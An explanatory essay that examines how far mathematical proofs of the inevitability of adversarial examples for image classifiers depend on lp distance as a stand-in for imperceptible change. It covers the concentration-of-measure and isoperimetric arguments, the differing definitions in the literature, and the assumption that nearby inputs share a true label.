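# How far proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable depend on lp distance as the measure of imperceptible change

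## What is the dispute about, and why does the choice of distance matter?

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". It receives a colour image as a list of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the popular CIFAR-10 dataset, is a list of 3,072 numbers, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528. Each picture is therefore a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label. Most current classifiers are neural networks, trained until their labels largely match those that people gave to a large set of examples.

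An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced such inputs by searching for a "hardly perceptible perturbation" that maximized a network's error. The same alteration could fool a second network trained on different data.

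Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some think machine classifiers work with concepts unlike ours. Others think adversarial examples are a by-product of high-dimensional space, so any classifier would have them whatever it had learned. The second conclusion relies on mathematical proofs that define a "small" change by a formula on pixel values, without accounting for human eyesight.

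### Measuring a change

Take a grey image of nine pixels, three by three, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The centre pixel is 0.9 and the other eight are 0.2, so the picture is a light dot on a dark ground. Now lower the centre to 0.5 and raise one corner to 0.5. The differences are 0.4 at the centre, 0.3 at the corner and zero elsewhere. An lp distance boils such a list of differences down to one number:

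- l0 counts the pixels that changed, which gives 2.
- l2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5.
- l-infinity is the largest single difference, 0.4.

For other values of p, the distance is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute differences, each raised to the power p. Lightening all nine pixels of the same image by 0.1 instead gives quite different distances.

| Change to the nine-pixel image | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
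|---|---|---|---|
| Centre down by 0.4, one corner up by 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All nine pixels up by 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The first change is smaller under l0, while the second is smaller under l2 and l-infinity. None of the three distances reflects the fact that the first change turns one bright dot into two equal dull ones, while the second leaves the same dot in a slightly paler picture. All three distances would stay the same if the same differences were scattered over other pixels, because an lp distance does not depend on where in the picture a change falls.

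The epsilon ball around an image contains every image within a chosen distance epsilon of it. With l-infinity and an epsilon of 0.2, the ball around the dot contains the paler picture and excludes the two-dot picture. With l0 and an epsilon of 2, the reverse is true. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the most common setting for CIFAR-10 as l-infinity with an epsilon of 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by this full amount produces a change with an l2 length of about 1.7. On a 224-by-224 image, the same epsilon allows an l2 length of about 12. By comparison, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the typical l2 distance between two ImageNet images at about 130.

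### The argument from diverging concepts

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value in a photograph by .007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. This changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave the photograph. They took such results to suggest that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts that convinces visitors who keep to the road.

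The argument is that adversarial examples show a classifier must respond to something that people ignore. A person and a classifier agree on almost every ordinary photograph of a cat, but this is weak evidence that they share a concept, since two quite different rules can give the same answers on the usual cases. Telling the rules apart requires cases where their answers differ. Adversarial examples are such cases, because the alteration changes the classifier's answer but not the person's. Their transfer from one network to another is some further evidence, because a random glitch in one network would be unlikely to recur in another.

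Writers on AI safety care about this for a reason that goes beyond image recognition. The LessWrong essay puts the worry as a machine that people believe they have taught to recognise birds, and that has in fact learned a "squiggly alien set in imagespace", with many obvious non-birds inside it and many obvious birds outside. If an AI system's categories differ from ours in that way, instructions that we frame in our categories may steer it somewhere we did not intend. (The essay itself ends up fairly hopeful. Its author suspects that better training will iron out most of the squiggles.)

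Salvatore and colleagues have tried to measure the divergence. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a network is more than 90% confident that the image is, say, a cat. After many repetitions, they estimate in how many independent directions the resulting images vary. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they find about 3,060 directions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs of a class. Since volume grows exponentially with dimension, they infer that the network accepts as cats exponentially many images that no person would. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because the human one is based on photographs in a data set, and nobody asked people which other images they would also accept as cats.

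### The geometric reply

The other side accepts these observations but denies that they tell us much about concepts. If every classifier of high-dimensional inputs has adversarial examples, then one that had learned exactly the human concept would have them too, so finding them in a machine cannot show that its concept differs from the human one.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, argued this from an artificial task. Their data were points on two spheres with a common centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere a point lay on. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A deliberate search still found mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random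 points lay 1.25 apart. For this task they proved a bound on the average distance to the nearest mistake that depends on the error rate and the dimension and is "independent of the model". They concluded that there is nothing "special" about adversarial examples as a class. On handwritten digits, however, they found trained networks to be considerably more fragile than geometry alone requires, and the first argument could still explain that extra fragility.

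With the spheres, unlike with photographs, a point's true label is its radius, so anyone can check that a short move along the sphere doesn't change the label.

*A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, gives a second example, which is the opposite of the first on this point. Draw points at random from a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and call a point "north" if its first coordinate is positive and "south" if it is negative. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of the first is 1/n on average. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, and here it implies that the first coordinate is smaller in size than 1/n^(1/4) with probability at least 1 − 1/√n. For n = 10,000, at least 99% of the points have a first coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1. These points are so close to the equator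 that a small change can move them across it and change the answer, even for the classifier that applies the true rule.

But pushing a point across the equator also changes its true label from north to south. The perfect classifier is right both before and after the push, so by the definition above the moved point is not an adversarial example. It looks like one only if we assume that such a small push can't change the true label.

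### The step that the theorems do not supply

With photographs the same assumption usually goes unmentioned. Written out, the inference from the proofs to the conclusion that people draw has three steps:

1. *A theorem about a distance.* For every classifier that meets certain conditions, most inputs lie within epsilon, in some stated distance, of an input to which the classifier gives a wrong label.
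2. *A bridge to human judgment.* Inputs within that distance of each other are the same to a human.
3. *The conclusion.* Every such classifier errs on most inputs after a change that a human would not notice, or would not count as a change of class.

The first step is mathematics, but the second is a claim about people, which geometry can't prove. The claim is trivially true at an epsilon of zero and false at an epsilon large enough to include every possible image. Where it stops holding in between depends on the pictures and on the people looking at them. Goodfellow and colleagues used an l-infinity epsilon of .25 for handwritten digits, about 35 times the .007 they used for their photograph. They defended it by noting that each pixel in the digits amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This is an argument for the second step, but only for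 digits at that radius, and it would be a poor argument for photographs.

Step 2 can also mean either that a person cannot tell the two images apart or, more loosely, that the person still calls the image a panda but may well see some graininess. The looser reading is easier to satisfy and is enough for a conclusion about misclassification, but it doesn't justify calling the change "imperceptible".

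Formal definitions tend to assume that a point close to the original has the same true label. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines an epsilon-adversarial example of a point from class c as any point within distance epsilon of it that the classifier places outside c. The definition doesn't involve any human judgment of the second point. It is a good definition for proving theorems. The paper concludes that the limits on robustness depend in part on "the metric used to measure perturbations", and it calls the question in its title ill-posed.

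*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) separates three definitions that researchers often conflate: the classifier's answer changes, its answer is wrong for the altered input, or its answer differs from the true label of the original input. The three are nearly equivalent if the classifier is accurate and a small change almost never alters the true label. The paper calls the second condition the proximity assumption, and it is the looser reading of step 2. More often, papers take this step without stating it as an assumption. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) introduces adversarial examples as pairs of pictures that seem identical to the human eye, then restates this "mathematically speaking" as a small norm of the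 difference. Its theorem, which covers networks with random weights and not every classifier, is about the norm.

Step 2 has to hold for more or less the whole ball, at the radius that the theorem requires, because a theorem of this kind guarantees that a misclassified point exists somewhere in the ball but does not produce it. If some images in the ball look different to a person, or belong to another class, the guaranteed point may be one of those. An attack in an experiment, by contrast, produces an actual image that somebody can look at. The argument from diverging concepts can therefore rely on human judgments of individual images, while the geometric reply depends on a claim about how people would judge nearly every image in the ball.

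The opposite failure, where a subtle change is large in lp distance, does less harm to the inference. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any lp distance. Such changes lie outside the ball, so they don't weaken a theorem about the inside of it. But they show that a classifier could be safe throughout the ball and still fail on changes that people barely notice.

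### Why lp distance became the standard

The original argument for l-infinity was based on the precision of cameras and file formats, not on human vision. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to differences below that. This argument does not cover the much larger values of epsilon that researchers later adopted, such as the usual 8/255, which is eight times that threshold.

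It spread mainly because it is convenient. Anyone can compute an lp distance from two lists of numbers, with no experiment and no volunteers. It is also easy to optimise against. For small changes a network behaves almost like a weighted sum of its inputs, and Bastounis and colleagues give an exact formula for the most damaging change of a given lp size to such a sum, for every p from 1 upwards. For l-infinity the formula is to move every number by the full epsilon, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by epsilon × m × n. An epsilon of 0.01 and an average weight of 0.1 thus shift the output by about 3 when there are 3,072 inputs, and by about 150 when there are 150,528. A single gradient calculation supplies the signs for a real network, which makes the attack very cheap. (Finding the exact worst case in the ball is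 computationally hard in general, so published robustness figures rest on the best attacks available and may be too flattering.)

Lp distance suited theorists because mathematicians had already worked out, for Euclidean and related distances, how fast a set grows when one adds every point within epsilon of it, and the inevitability proofs rely on results of that kind. A fixed norm and epsilon also let different laboratories compare scores. By 2018 Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had counted well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker may alter a given image by up to epsilon in some lp norm. They judged lp distance a poor proxy for what people see, but granted that a sufficiently small lp change is indistinguishable from no change.

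The ball also removes the need for people to label altered images. In adversarial training, a network learns from altered images as well as the originals, and each altered image needs a label. Collecting millions of labels from people would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow and colleagues described replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one "that copies labels from nearby points".

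## How do the inevitability proofs work?

The best-known proofs rest on the fact that, in a high-dimensional space, the points within a short distance of any set that is not too small cover almost the whole space. If that set contains all the inputs to which a classifier gives some other label, then almost every input is a short distance from an input with a different label. The argument holds regardless of how the classifier works or what it has learned. Shafahi and colleagues give a simple version for data on a sphere and then adapt it to images.

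### How a set grows on a sphere

Suppose the inputs are points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The distance between two of them is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface. The expansion of a set by ε is the set together with every point within distance ε of it.

On an ordinary globe, extending the northern hemisphere by a band of width 0.1 south of the equator (about 640 kilometres on the Earth) raises its coverage from 50% to 55% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, a band of the same width raises it from 50% to more than 99.9999%, because points crowd around the equator, as in the north-and-south example. A single coordinate of a random point has a typical size of 1/√n, or 0.018 when n is 3,072, so the band extends more than five times as far from the equator as the typical southern point.

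A hemisphere is a tidy set, and the regions of a real classifier may be very ragged. The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere takes care of this. If a set covers at least half of the sphere, its expansion by ε is at least as large as the expansion of a hemisphere by ε. Roughly, a ragged set has more boundary than a hemisphere and so gains more when it grows. One calculation for the hemisphere therefore gives a lower limit for every such set, whatever its shape. The expanded hemisphere covers at least this fraction of the sphere:

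1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and √(π/8) is about 0.63. The part left uncovered shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises.

### From growing sets to adversarial examples

The proof applies to any classifier and any class, say "cat", that the classifier assigns to at most half of the sphere. This condition excludes at most one class. The proof then considers a cat drawn at random. Cats need not be spread evenly, and V_c is the ratio of their peak density to the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. If cats fill a tenth of the sphere evenly, V_c is 10.

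1. The classifier calls at most half of the sphere "cat", so the points that it labels otherwise fill at least half.
2. Expand this set of other labels by ε. By the isoperimetric inequality, it now covers all of the sphere except a share of at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
3. Call a cat safe if the classifier labels it "cat" and does the same for every point within ε of it. A safe cat cannot lie in the expanded set, so all the safe cats lie in the small part left over.
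4. Cats may crowd into that part, but they can be at most V_c times as dense there as an even spread. The probability that a random cat is safe is therefore at most V_c times the share in step 2.
5. The classifier either mislabels every other cat or gives a different label to some point within ε of it. The probability of this is at least 1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

With 3,072 dimensions, an ε of 0.1 and a V_c of 10, at most 1.4 in a million cat images are safe. Two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.57 apart, a quarter of the way round, so a step of 0.1 is short.

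Only step 2 depends on the choice of distance. The other four steps would work for any distance, so whether the proof works for a given distance depends on whether that distance has an inequality like the one for the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues also extend the bound to l2 and l-infinity with the same ε, because the straight line between two points is never longer than the path along the surface, and the largest difference in any one coordinate is never greater than the length of the straight line. This kind of comparison carries a theorem over only to distances that are never larger than the original.

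The conclusion also covers two kinds of unsafe cat, those the classifier mislabels and those it labels correctly but that have a differently labelled neighbour. A classifier that calls everything "dog" leaves no cat safe because it mislabels them all. We can infer adversarial examples from the theorem only when the classifier is fairly accurate, since most of the unsafe cats must then be of the second kind.

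### From the sphere to images

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube in n dimensions, where the inequality for the sphere does not apply. In the cube, which shape grows slowest depends on the volume of the set and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues get around this by using the bell curve, for which mathematicians know the slowest-growing shape.

The proof for the cube starts with n independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve and replaces each with the proportion of the curve below it. The new numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so together they form a random point of the cube. The replacement also brings points closer together, because the proportion rises by at most 1/√(2π), about 0.4, per unit. Expanding a set in the cube by ε therefore takes in at least as much probability as expanding the corresponding set of original points by 2.5ε. Of the sets of original points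 that hold half of the probability, the slowest to grow is everything on one side of a flat cut through the centre. After expanding by 2.5ε, it holds Φ(2.5ε) of the probability, where Φ(z) is the proportion of the bell curve below z. The proof then continues as on the sphere.

For l2, a random image of the class is either mislabelled or within ε of a differently labelled image with probability at least

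1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

Shafahi and colleagues state their theorem with exp(−2πε²), but the inequality they derive it from supports only exp(−πε²). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use πε² when they restate the theorem in their study of input dimensionality, as do the figures below. At an ε of 0.5, the printed version gives 93% and the corrected version gives 85%.

U_c is the peak density of the class. The cube of all possible images has a volume of 1, so a class spread evenly over it has a density of 1 everywhere, and no class can have a lower peak. A class spread evenly over a tenth of the cube has a U_c of 10. Once U_c is large enough, the bound falls to zero and no longer guarantees that adversarial examples exist.

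| l2 distance ε | Images mislabelled or vulnerable if U_c = 1 | U_c at which the guarantee disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 85% | about 6.9 |
| 1 | at least 99.3% | about 145 |
| 2 | at least 99.99997% | about 3.6 million |

These distances are short. For 32-by-32 colour images, the cube's diagonal is 55 and two images of random static are about 23 apart. The number of dimensions, n, doesn't appear in the formula, but the diagonal grows with √n, so an ε of 1 becomes a smaller change relative to the space as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show the effect of n by fixing the average squared change per pixel value. If the typical change to each value is 0.02, the guarantee holds up to a U_c of about 330 for 32-by-32 images and more than 10⁸³ for 224-by-224 images.

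Peak densities in high dimensions can be large enough to remove the guarantee. Suppose that a class is spread evenly over the cube, except that three of its 3,072 values always lie in the upper half of their range. Its peak density, U_c, is then 2³ = 8, which is enough to remove the guarantee at an ε of 0.5. Eight such values remove it at an ε of 1. If all 3,072 values keep to one half of their range, U_c is 2³⁰⁷² and the guarantee starts only at an ε of about 26, which is more than the distance between two images of static. The theorem does not determine how concentrated real photographs are, so that has to be measured.

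Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker statement under a weaker condition. If the class occupies more than ½ · exp(−πε²) of the cube, at least one of its images has a differently labelled neighbour. At an ε of 10, the size of the changes in one of their illustrations, this fraction is about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷. A class can still be too small to meet the condition. Even a box that keeps 99.7% of the range of each value in a 224-by-224 image occupies a smaller fraction of the cube.

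The cube theorem gives the same bound for l-infinity, the distance experimenters use most, as for l2. The bound is weak for l-infinity because a change of 1 is enough to turn a black image white. At the usual setting of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when U_c is 1. The sharper expression Φ(2.5ε) gives 53%, but up to 50 of those 53 points may be images that the classifier mislabels before any change. A better proof would not help much, since some classifiers have regions that grow this slowly. For example, if a classifier checks only whether a single pixel value is above 0.5, only about 3% of the cube lies within 8/255 of the boundary on each side.

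The proof for l0 gives a separate bound, 1 − 2U_c · exp(−ε²/n), where ε is the number of values that change. If U_c is 1, changing 128 of 3,072 values is enough to produce adversarial examples for 99% of images.

### Growing the set of mistakes

Shafahi and colleagues prove their theorems by expanding the set of all inputs with another label. Gilmer and colleagues instead expand the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Their two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions were the first example of the geometric reply.

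Suppose that a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere. By another isoperimetric result, the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake is greatest when the mistakes form a single round cap around a pole. Even then the distance is small in 500 dimensions, because almost all points lie near the equator. The typical size of a coordinate is 0.045, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its centre, so a cap that holds 1% of the points must extend down to about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10 above the equator. The average distance to a mistake is therefore at most about 0.10, however the mistakes are arranged.

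In general, the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error is about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion of the bell curve into standard deviations. This limit rises slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the error rate ten thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the limit, to 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on the task, using three designs, five training set sizes and four random starting points for each combination. The largest network had 29 million parameters. Whenever they could measure an error rate, the average distance to the nearest mistake their search found was close to the maximum the formula allows. The networks were thus about as robust as their error rates permitted, and design made little difference.

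They remark that the theorem reduces the question of why models are vulnerable to the question of why any error remains. Geometry does not explain why error remains, as one of their own networks illustrates. This "quadratic" network squares the coordinates of a point (after a rotation), adds up the squares with learned weights and compares the total with 1. It solves the task perfectly if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned such weights and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random tests, yet most of its weights lay outside that range. On a typical point, the effects of the weights that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker looks for the rare points where they don't.

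In this case the adversarial examples did reveal that the network had failed to learn the true rule, just as the argument from diverging concepts would have it. The geometry explains why the mistakes are so close to ordinary points, but the existence of the mistakes has to do with what the network learned. (The extra fragility that Gilmer and colleagues found on handwritten digits is large. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, while an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had mistakes at an average distance of 1.3.)

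### Whether the label changes or is wrong

The concentric-spheres theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes, because such a classifier has no error region to expand. The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues do apply to it. The results are consistent because the two groups use "adversarial example" to mean different things.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the two meanings the prediction-change and error-region definitions. Under the prediction-change definition, the classifier must label the altered input differently from the original. Under the error-region definition, its label must be wrong for the altered input itself. A perfect classifier therefore has no adversarial examples at any distance under the error-region definition, but it can have them very close to most inputs under the prediction-change definition.

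An imperfect classifier can also be robust by the prediction-change definition but fragile by the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. Suppose each input is a list of random yes-or-no answers, and its true label is "positive" when answers 1 and 2 are both yes. A classifier has learned an overly strict rule that requires answers 1 to 20 to all be yes, so it labels almost every list "negative". To change that label, someone has to turn every no among the 20 answers into a yes, which takes ten changes on average. To make the classifier wrong, it is nearly always enough to make answers 1 and 2 yes, which takes one change on average. The list is then truly positive, but the classifier still labels it negative.

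The paper recommends the error-region definition and proves an inevitability theorem for it. The inputs are lists of random bits, and the distance between two lists is the number of bits that differ. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of lists of 10,000 bits, then allowing about 117 flips expands the set of lists that can reach a mistake from that 1% to at least half of all lists, and allowing about 234 expands it to at least 99%.

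For any input that the classifier gets right, Shafahi and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example amounts to a change of prediction. None of the proof's five steps uses the altered point's true label, or could use it, because the theorem treats classes only as densities from which to draw the original point and has no rule that gives every point a true label. The altered point may therefore actually belong to the class that the classifier assigns it.

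Suppose the north-and-south example has 3,072 dimensions and the northern points are spread evenly over their hemisphere, so that V_c is 2. The sphere theorem then shows that at least 97% of northern points have such a neighbour within a distance of 0.05, even for the perfect classifier.

Switching to the error-region definition solves only part of the problem, because an error-region theorem guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the nearby point, but not that this point keeps the original's true label. In the list of yes-or-no answers, the change that produced a misclassified point also changed the true label. The concentric spheres avoid this only because Gilmer and colleagues searched for mistakes on the inner sphere, where every point has the same true label, and nobody has a comparable surface for photographs of cats. Diochnos and colleagues call the assumption that nearby points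 share a true label "truth proximity". They accept it for images that look similar to people but warn that it does not hold in general.

### The distances in the theorems

The survey by Bastounis and colleagues helps show how far this dependence on a mathematical distance extends beyond a few famous papers. It tabulates twelve rigorous results and how each one measures the size of a change. Six use l2, two use l-infinity, and two cover lp norms more generally. One of those last two, by Shafahi and colleagues, also uses geodesic distance. The table's "norm" column lists the remaining two as "arbitrary".

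Some of the twelve results concern only linear classifiers, or networks of a particular size on specially constructed data, and don't use the isoperimetric argument. The list also leaves out theorems for more general spaces. Still, the survey's table describes every theorem by a vector norm or a geodesic distance, even though the survey opens with a photograph of a peacock that a network labels "scorpion" after a change the eye cannot detect.

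"Arbitrary norm" covers fewer measures of change than it may seem to. A norm assigns a size to the list of differences between two images, regardless of the images themselves, so a given pattern of differences has the same size in every picture. But how noticeable those differences are to people depends greatly on what is in the picture. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an ox that they altered until a network classified it as a traffic light. The change visibly spoiled the smooth sky when they limited it by l-infinity, but they could hide it in the grass when they limited the number of altered pixels instead.

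## What must a distance be like for the argument to go through?

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a version of the inevitability argument for any distance under which probability concentrates. The distance need not be geodesic or come from a norm.

### The general theorem

The theorem starts from a set of possible inputs, a distance between them and a probability distribution over them. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the probability. If α(b) is tiny even for a short distance b, almost all of the probability lies within that short distance of every such set.

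Suppose that a classifier is wrong with probability e. The proof expands its error region in two stages:

1. If e is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Otherwise at least half would lie further away than that. Expanding this remote half by b₁ would miss at most α(b₁), which is less than e, so the expansion would have to take in some errors. Those errors would then be within b₁ of inputs that are supposed to be further than b₁ from any error.
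2. The expanded error region now holds more than half of the probability, so expanding it by another b₂ misses at most α(b₂). All the other inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

On the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, α(0.052) is below 1%. So if a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere, at least 99% of the sphere is within 0.104 of an error. The isoperimetric inequality gives a shorter distance, 0.084, but is available only for certain spaces.

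The proof uses two properties of the distance. Stage 1 needs symmetry, meaning that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Stage 2 needs the triangle inequality, which ensures that a step of b₁ followed by a step of b₂ covers a distance of at most b₁ + b₂. Neither property depends on pixels. For claims about perception, the two steps combined must be imperceptible, since a person may miss each step and still notice both together.

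Any other set of inputs can replace the error region in the argument. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use this to cover targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Suppose a classifier on the same sphere gives the label "ostrich" to one point in a thousand. From 99% of the sphere, a move of at most 0.052 is enough to leave any class that covers less than half the sphere, and a move of at most 0.117 is enough to reach "ostrich". The difference between these two distances shrinks as the dimension grows.

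Many spaces concentrate more strongly as their dimension n rises. A sequence of spaces is a normal Lévy family, after the mathematician Paul Lévy, if there are constants k₁ and k₂ such that

α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂ · b² · n)

In such a family, a classifier with a fixed error rate has errors within a distance of order 1/√n of almost every input. Distances here are usually scaled so that two typical inputs stay about 1 apart, whatever n is. The examples that Mahloujifar and colleagues list include the sphere and the cube, but also the rotations of n-dimensional space and the possible orders of a deck of n cards, where the distance is the share of positions that hold a different card. (*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, a 2025 paper, applies an inequality for rotations to networks with random weights.)

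Another family on the list consists of n independent draws of any kind, where the distance between two inputs is the share of draws that differ. Each draw can be a labelled photograph, so that the input is an entire training set. Suppose that 1% of random training sets of 50,000 examples lead a learning algorithm to mislabel one particular picture. Then, for at least 99% of training sets, replacing about 680 examples with other correctly labelled ones is enough to produce that mistake.

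Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that "natural" spaces are more likely to be Lévy families than not. However, their examples have many independent parts or a great deal of symmetry, and photographs don't obviously have either. Distances without concentration are also easy to construct. For example, if any two different images are exactly 1 apart, the distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but expanding a set by 0.99 adds nothing to it, so α(0.99) is 1/2 for any evenly spread distribution.

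### One cube, four distances

The choice of p also matters. The table gives the distance at which at least 99% of the images in a class are either mislabelled or vulnerable. It uses the inequalities that Shafahi and colleagues derive for the cube, with 3,072 pixel values and the class spread evenly over the whole cube. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values.

| Distance | 99% guarantee starts at | Greatest distance in the cube | Ratio |
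|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 128 | 3,072 | 4% |
| l1 | 51 | 3,072 | 1.7% |
| l2 | 0.93 | 55 | 1.7% |
| l-infinity | 0.93 | 1 | 93% |

Under the first three distances, the guarantee holds for changes that are small relative to the cube. Under l-infinity, it holds only when the attacker may change the picture almost completely. A better proof could not lower the l-infinity threshold below 0.49, because the classifier that checks a single pixel value reaches the 99% mark only at that distance, under both l2 and l-infinity. That is less than 1% of the greatest l2 distance but about half of the greatest l-infinity distance.

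The l-infinity guarantee still has some force at small distances, because it is stronger for small classes. With a thousand labels, at least one label covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. If that label's class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube and the classifier labels every image in the class correctly, the sharper form of the bound shows that at least 23% of those images have a differently labelled neighbour within 8/255. With ten labels and a class that fills a tenth of the cube, the figure is 13%. Neither figure rises as pixels are added, so this is no longer an effect of high dimension.

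Shafahi and colleagues observe that l-infinity guarantees are much stronger on the sphere, where the 99% mark comes at 0.052 in 3,072 dimensions. Most of this advantage comes from scale, because the coordinates of a point on the unit sphere are tiny. The largest coordinate difference between two random points is only about 0.09, so the guarantee still requires a perturbation of more than half the typical l-infinity distance between two points, compared with about 4% of the typical distance in l2.

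### Moving a guarantee to another distance

A guarantee for one distance can carry over to another without a new proof. If the new distance is never more than L times the old one, an input within ε of an error under the old distance is within L × ε of the same error under the new one. This inequality has to hold for every pair of inputs within ε of each other under the old distance, but not for pairs farther apart.

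The table shows a weaker result for l-infinity than for l1, even though L is smaller, because L × ε has to be compared with the scale of the new distance. From l2 to l1, L is √n, or 55 for 3,072 values. The guarantee and the greatest distance both grow by that factor, so their ratio stays the same. From l2 to l-infinity, L is 1, so the guarantee stays at 0.93 while the greatest distance shrinks from 55 to 1.

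The distance that matters in the dispute about adversarial examples is one that measures how visible a change is to people, scaled so that they start to notice it at 1. A theorem that guarantees an adversarial example within l2 distance ε then guarantees an unnoticeable one only if L × ε is below 1, where L is the most visibility that a change can have per unit of l2 length. A change of l2 length 1 can shift all 3,072 values by less than 5 of the 255 brightness steps, switch one colour value of one pixel from zero to full, or draw a faint line across a face. L has to cover the most visible pattern, because the theorem does not determine which pattern leads to the error.

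If L is 5, the ε in the l2 guarantee falls from 0.93 to 0.2. For a class that fills half the cube and that the classifier labels perfectly, this lowers the guaranteed share of vulnerable images from 98% to 38%. For the more concentrated classes that real data may form, the guarantee could vanish.

For some pairs of distances there is no finite L. A change to every pixel value can be arbitrarily small under l2 and still have an l0 distance of 3,072, which is why Shafahi and colleagues needed a separate proof for l0. There would also be no finite L for a distance that jumps as soon as a picture stops being a cat. To extend the theorems' guarantees to a new distance, someone has to bound L or prove concentration for that distance directly. A new distance that is more faithful to human vision does not refute the theorems for that reason alone.

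### When the classes lie apart

Suppose half of all inputs are cats and half are dogs, and every cat is more than ε away from every dog. Expanding the set of cats by ε adds no dogs, so the expanded set still holds only half of the probability and α(ε) is 1/2. Stage 1 then requires an error rate above 50%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee adversarial examples for any useful classifier.

If the gap between classes is more than 2ε, a classifier that assigns every input to the nearest class is completely robust to changes of up to ε. An image of a cat changed by ε is still at most ε from the cats and more than ε from the dogs. A distance based on human judgments of similarity would probably put cats and dogs further apart, relative to the differences among cats, than pixel distance does. If so, improving the distance would tend to weaken the argument for inevitability.

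*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that robust classifiers exist for a general group of distributions of this kind. Its term for them, "strongly concentrated", is confusing because it refers to classes packed into a small volume, whereas concentration of measure means that large sets are close to almost every point. The result doesn't contradict the cube theorem, whose guarantee requires classes with a low peak density, which fill too much of the cube to leave wide gaps. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate the paper's necessary condition as requiring at least one class to lie almost entirely in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Tight packing is not sufficient, since two tightly packed classes can still be next to each other. The existence proof also doesn't supply a general method for finding the robust classifier.

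### Concentration inside a class

A gap between the classes makes robustness possible, but a classifier that makes even rare mistakes can still be vulnerable, because the two-stage proof also applies within a single class. If cats were spread evenly over their own sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a classifier could leave half of them with no adversarial example within a distance of 0.1 only if it mislabelled fewer than 1.4 cats in ten million.

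Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, built a general theorem on this idea and called it the strong "no free lunch" theorem. It requires each class to satisfy a transportation-cost inequality, which limits how far the class's probability must move to become another distribution. Squeezing the whole class into a part that holds a share s of its probability requires a root-mean-square movement of at most σ√(2 ln(1/s)), under the plan that minimizes this distance. Here σ is the noise level of the class, which for a bell-shaped class is the standard deviation in the most variable direction.

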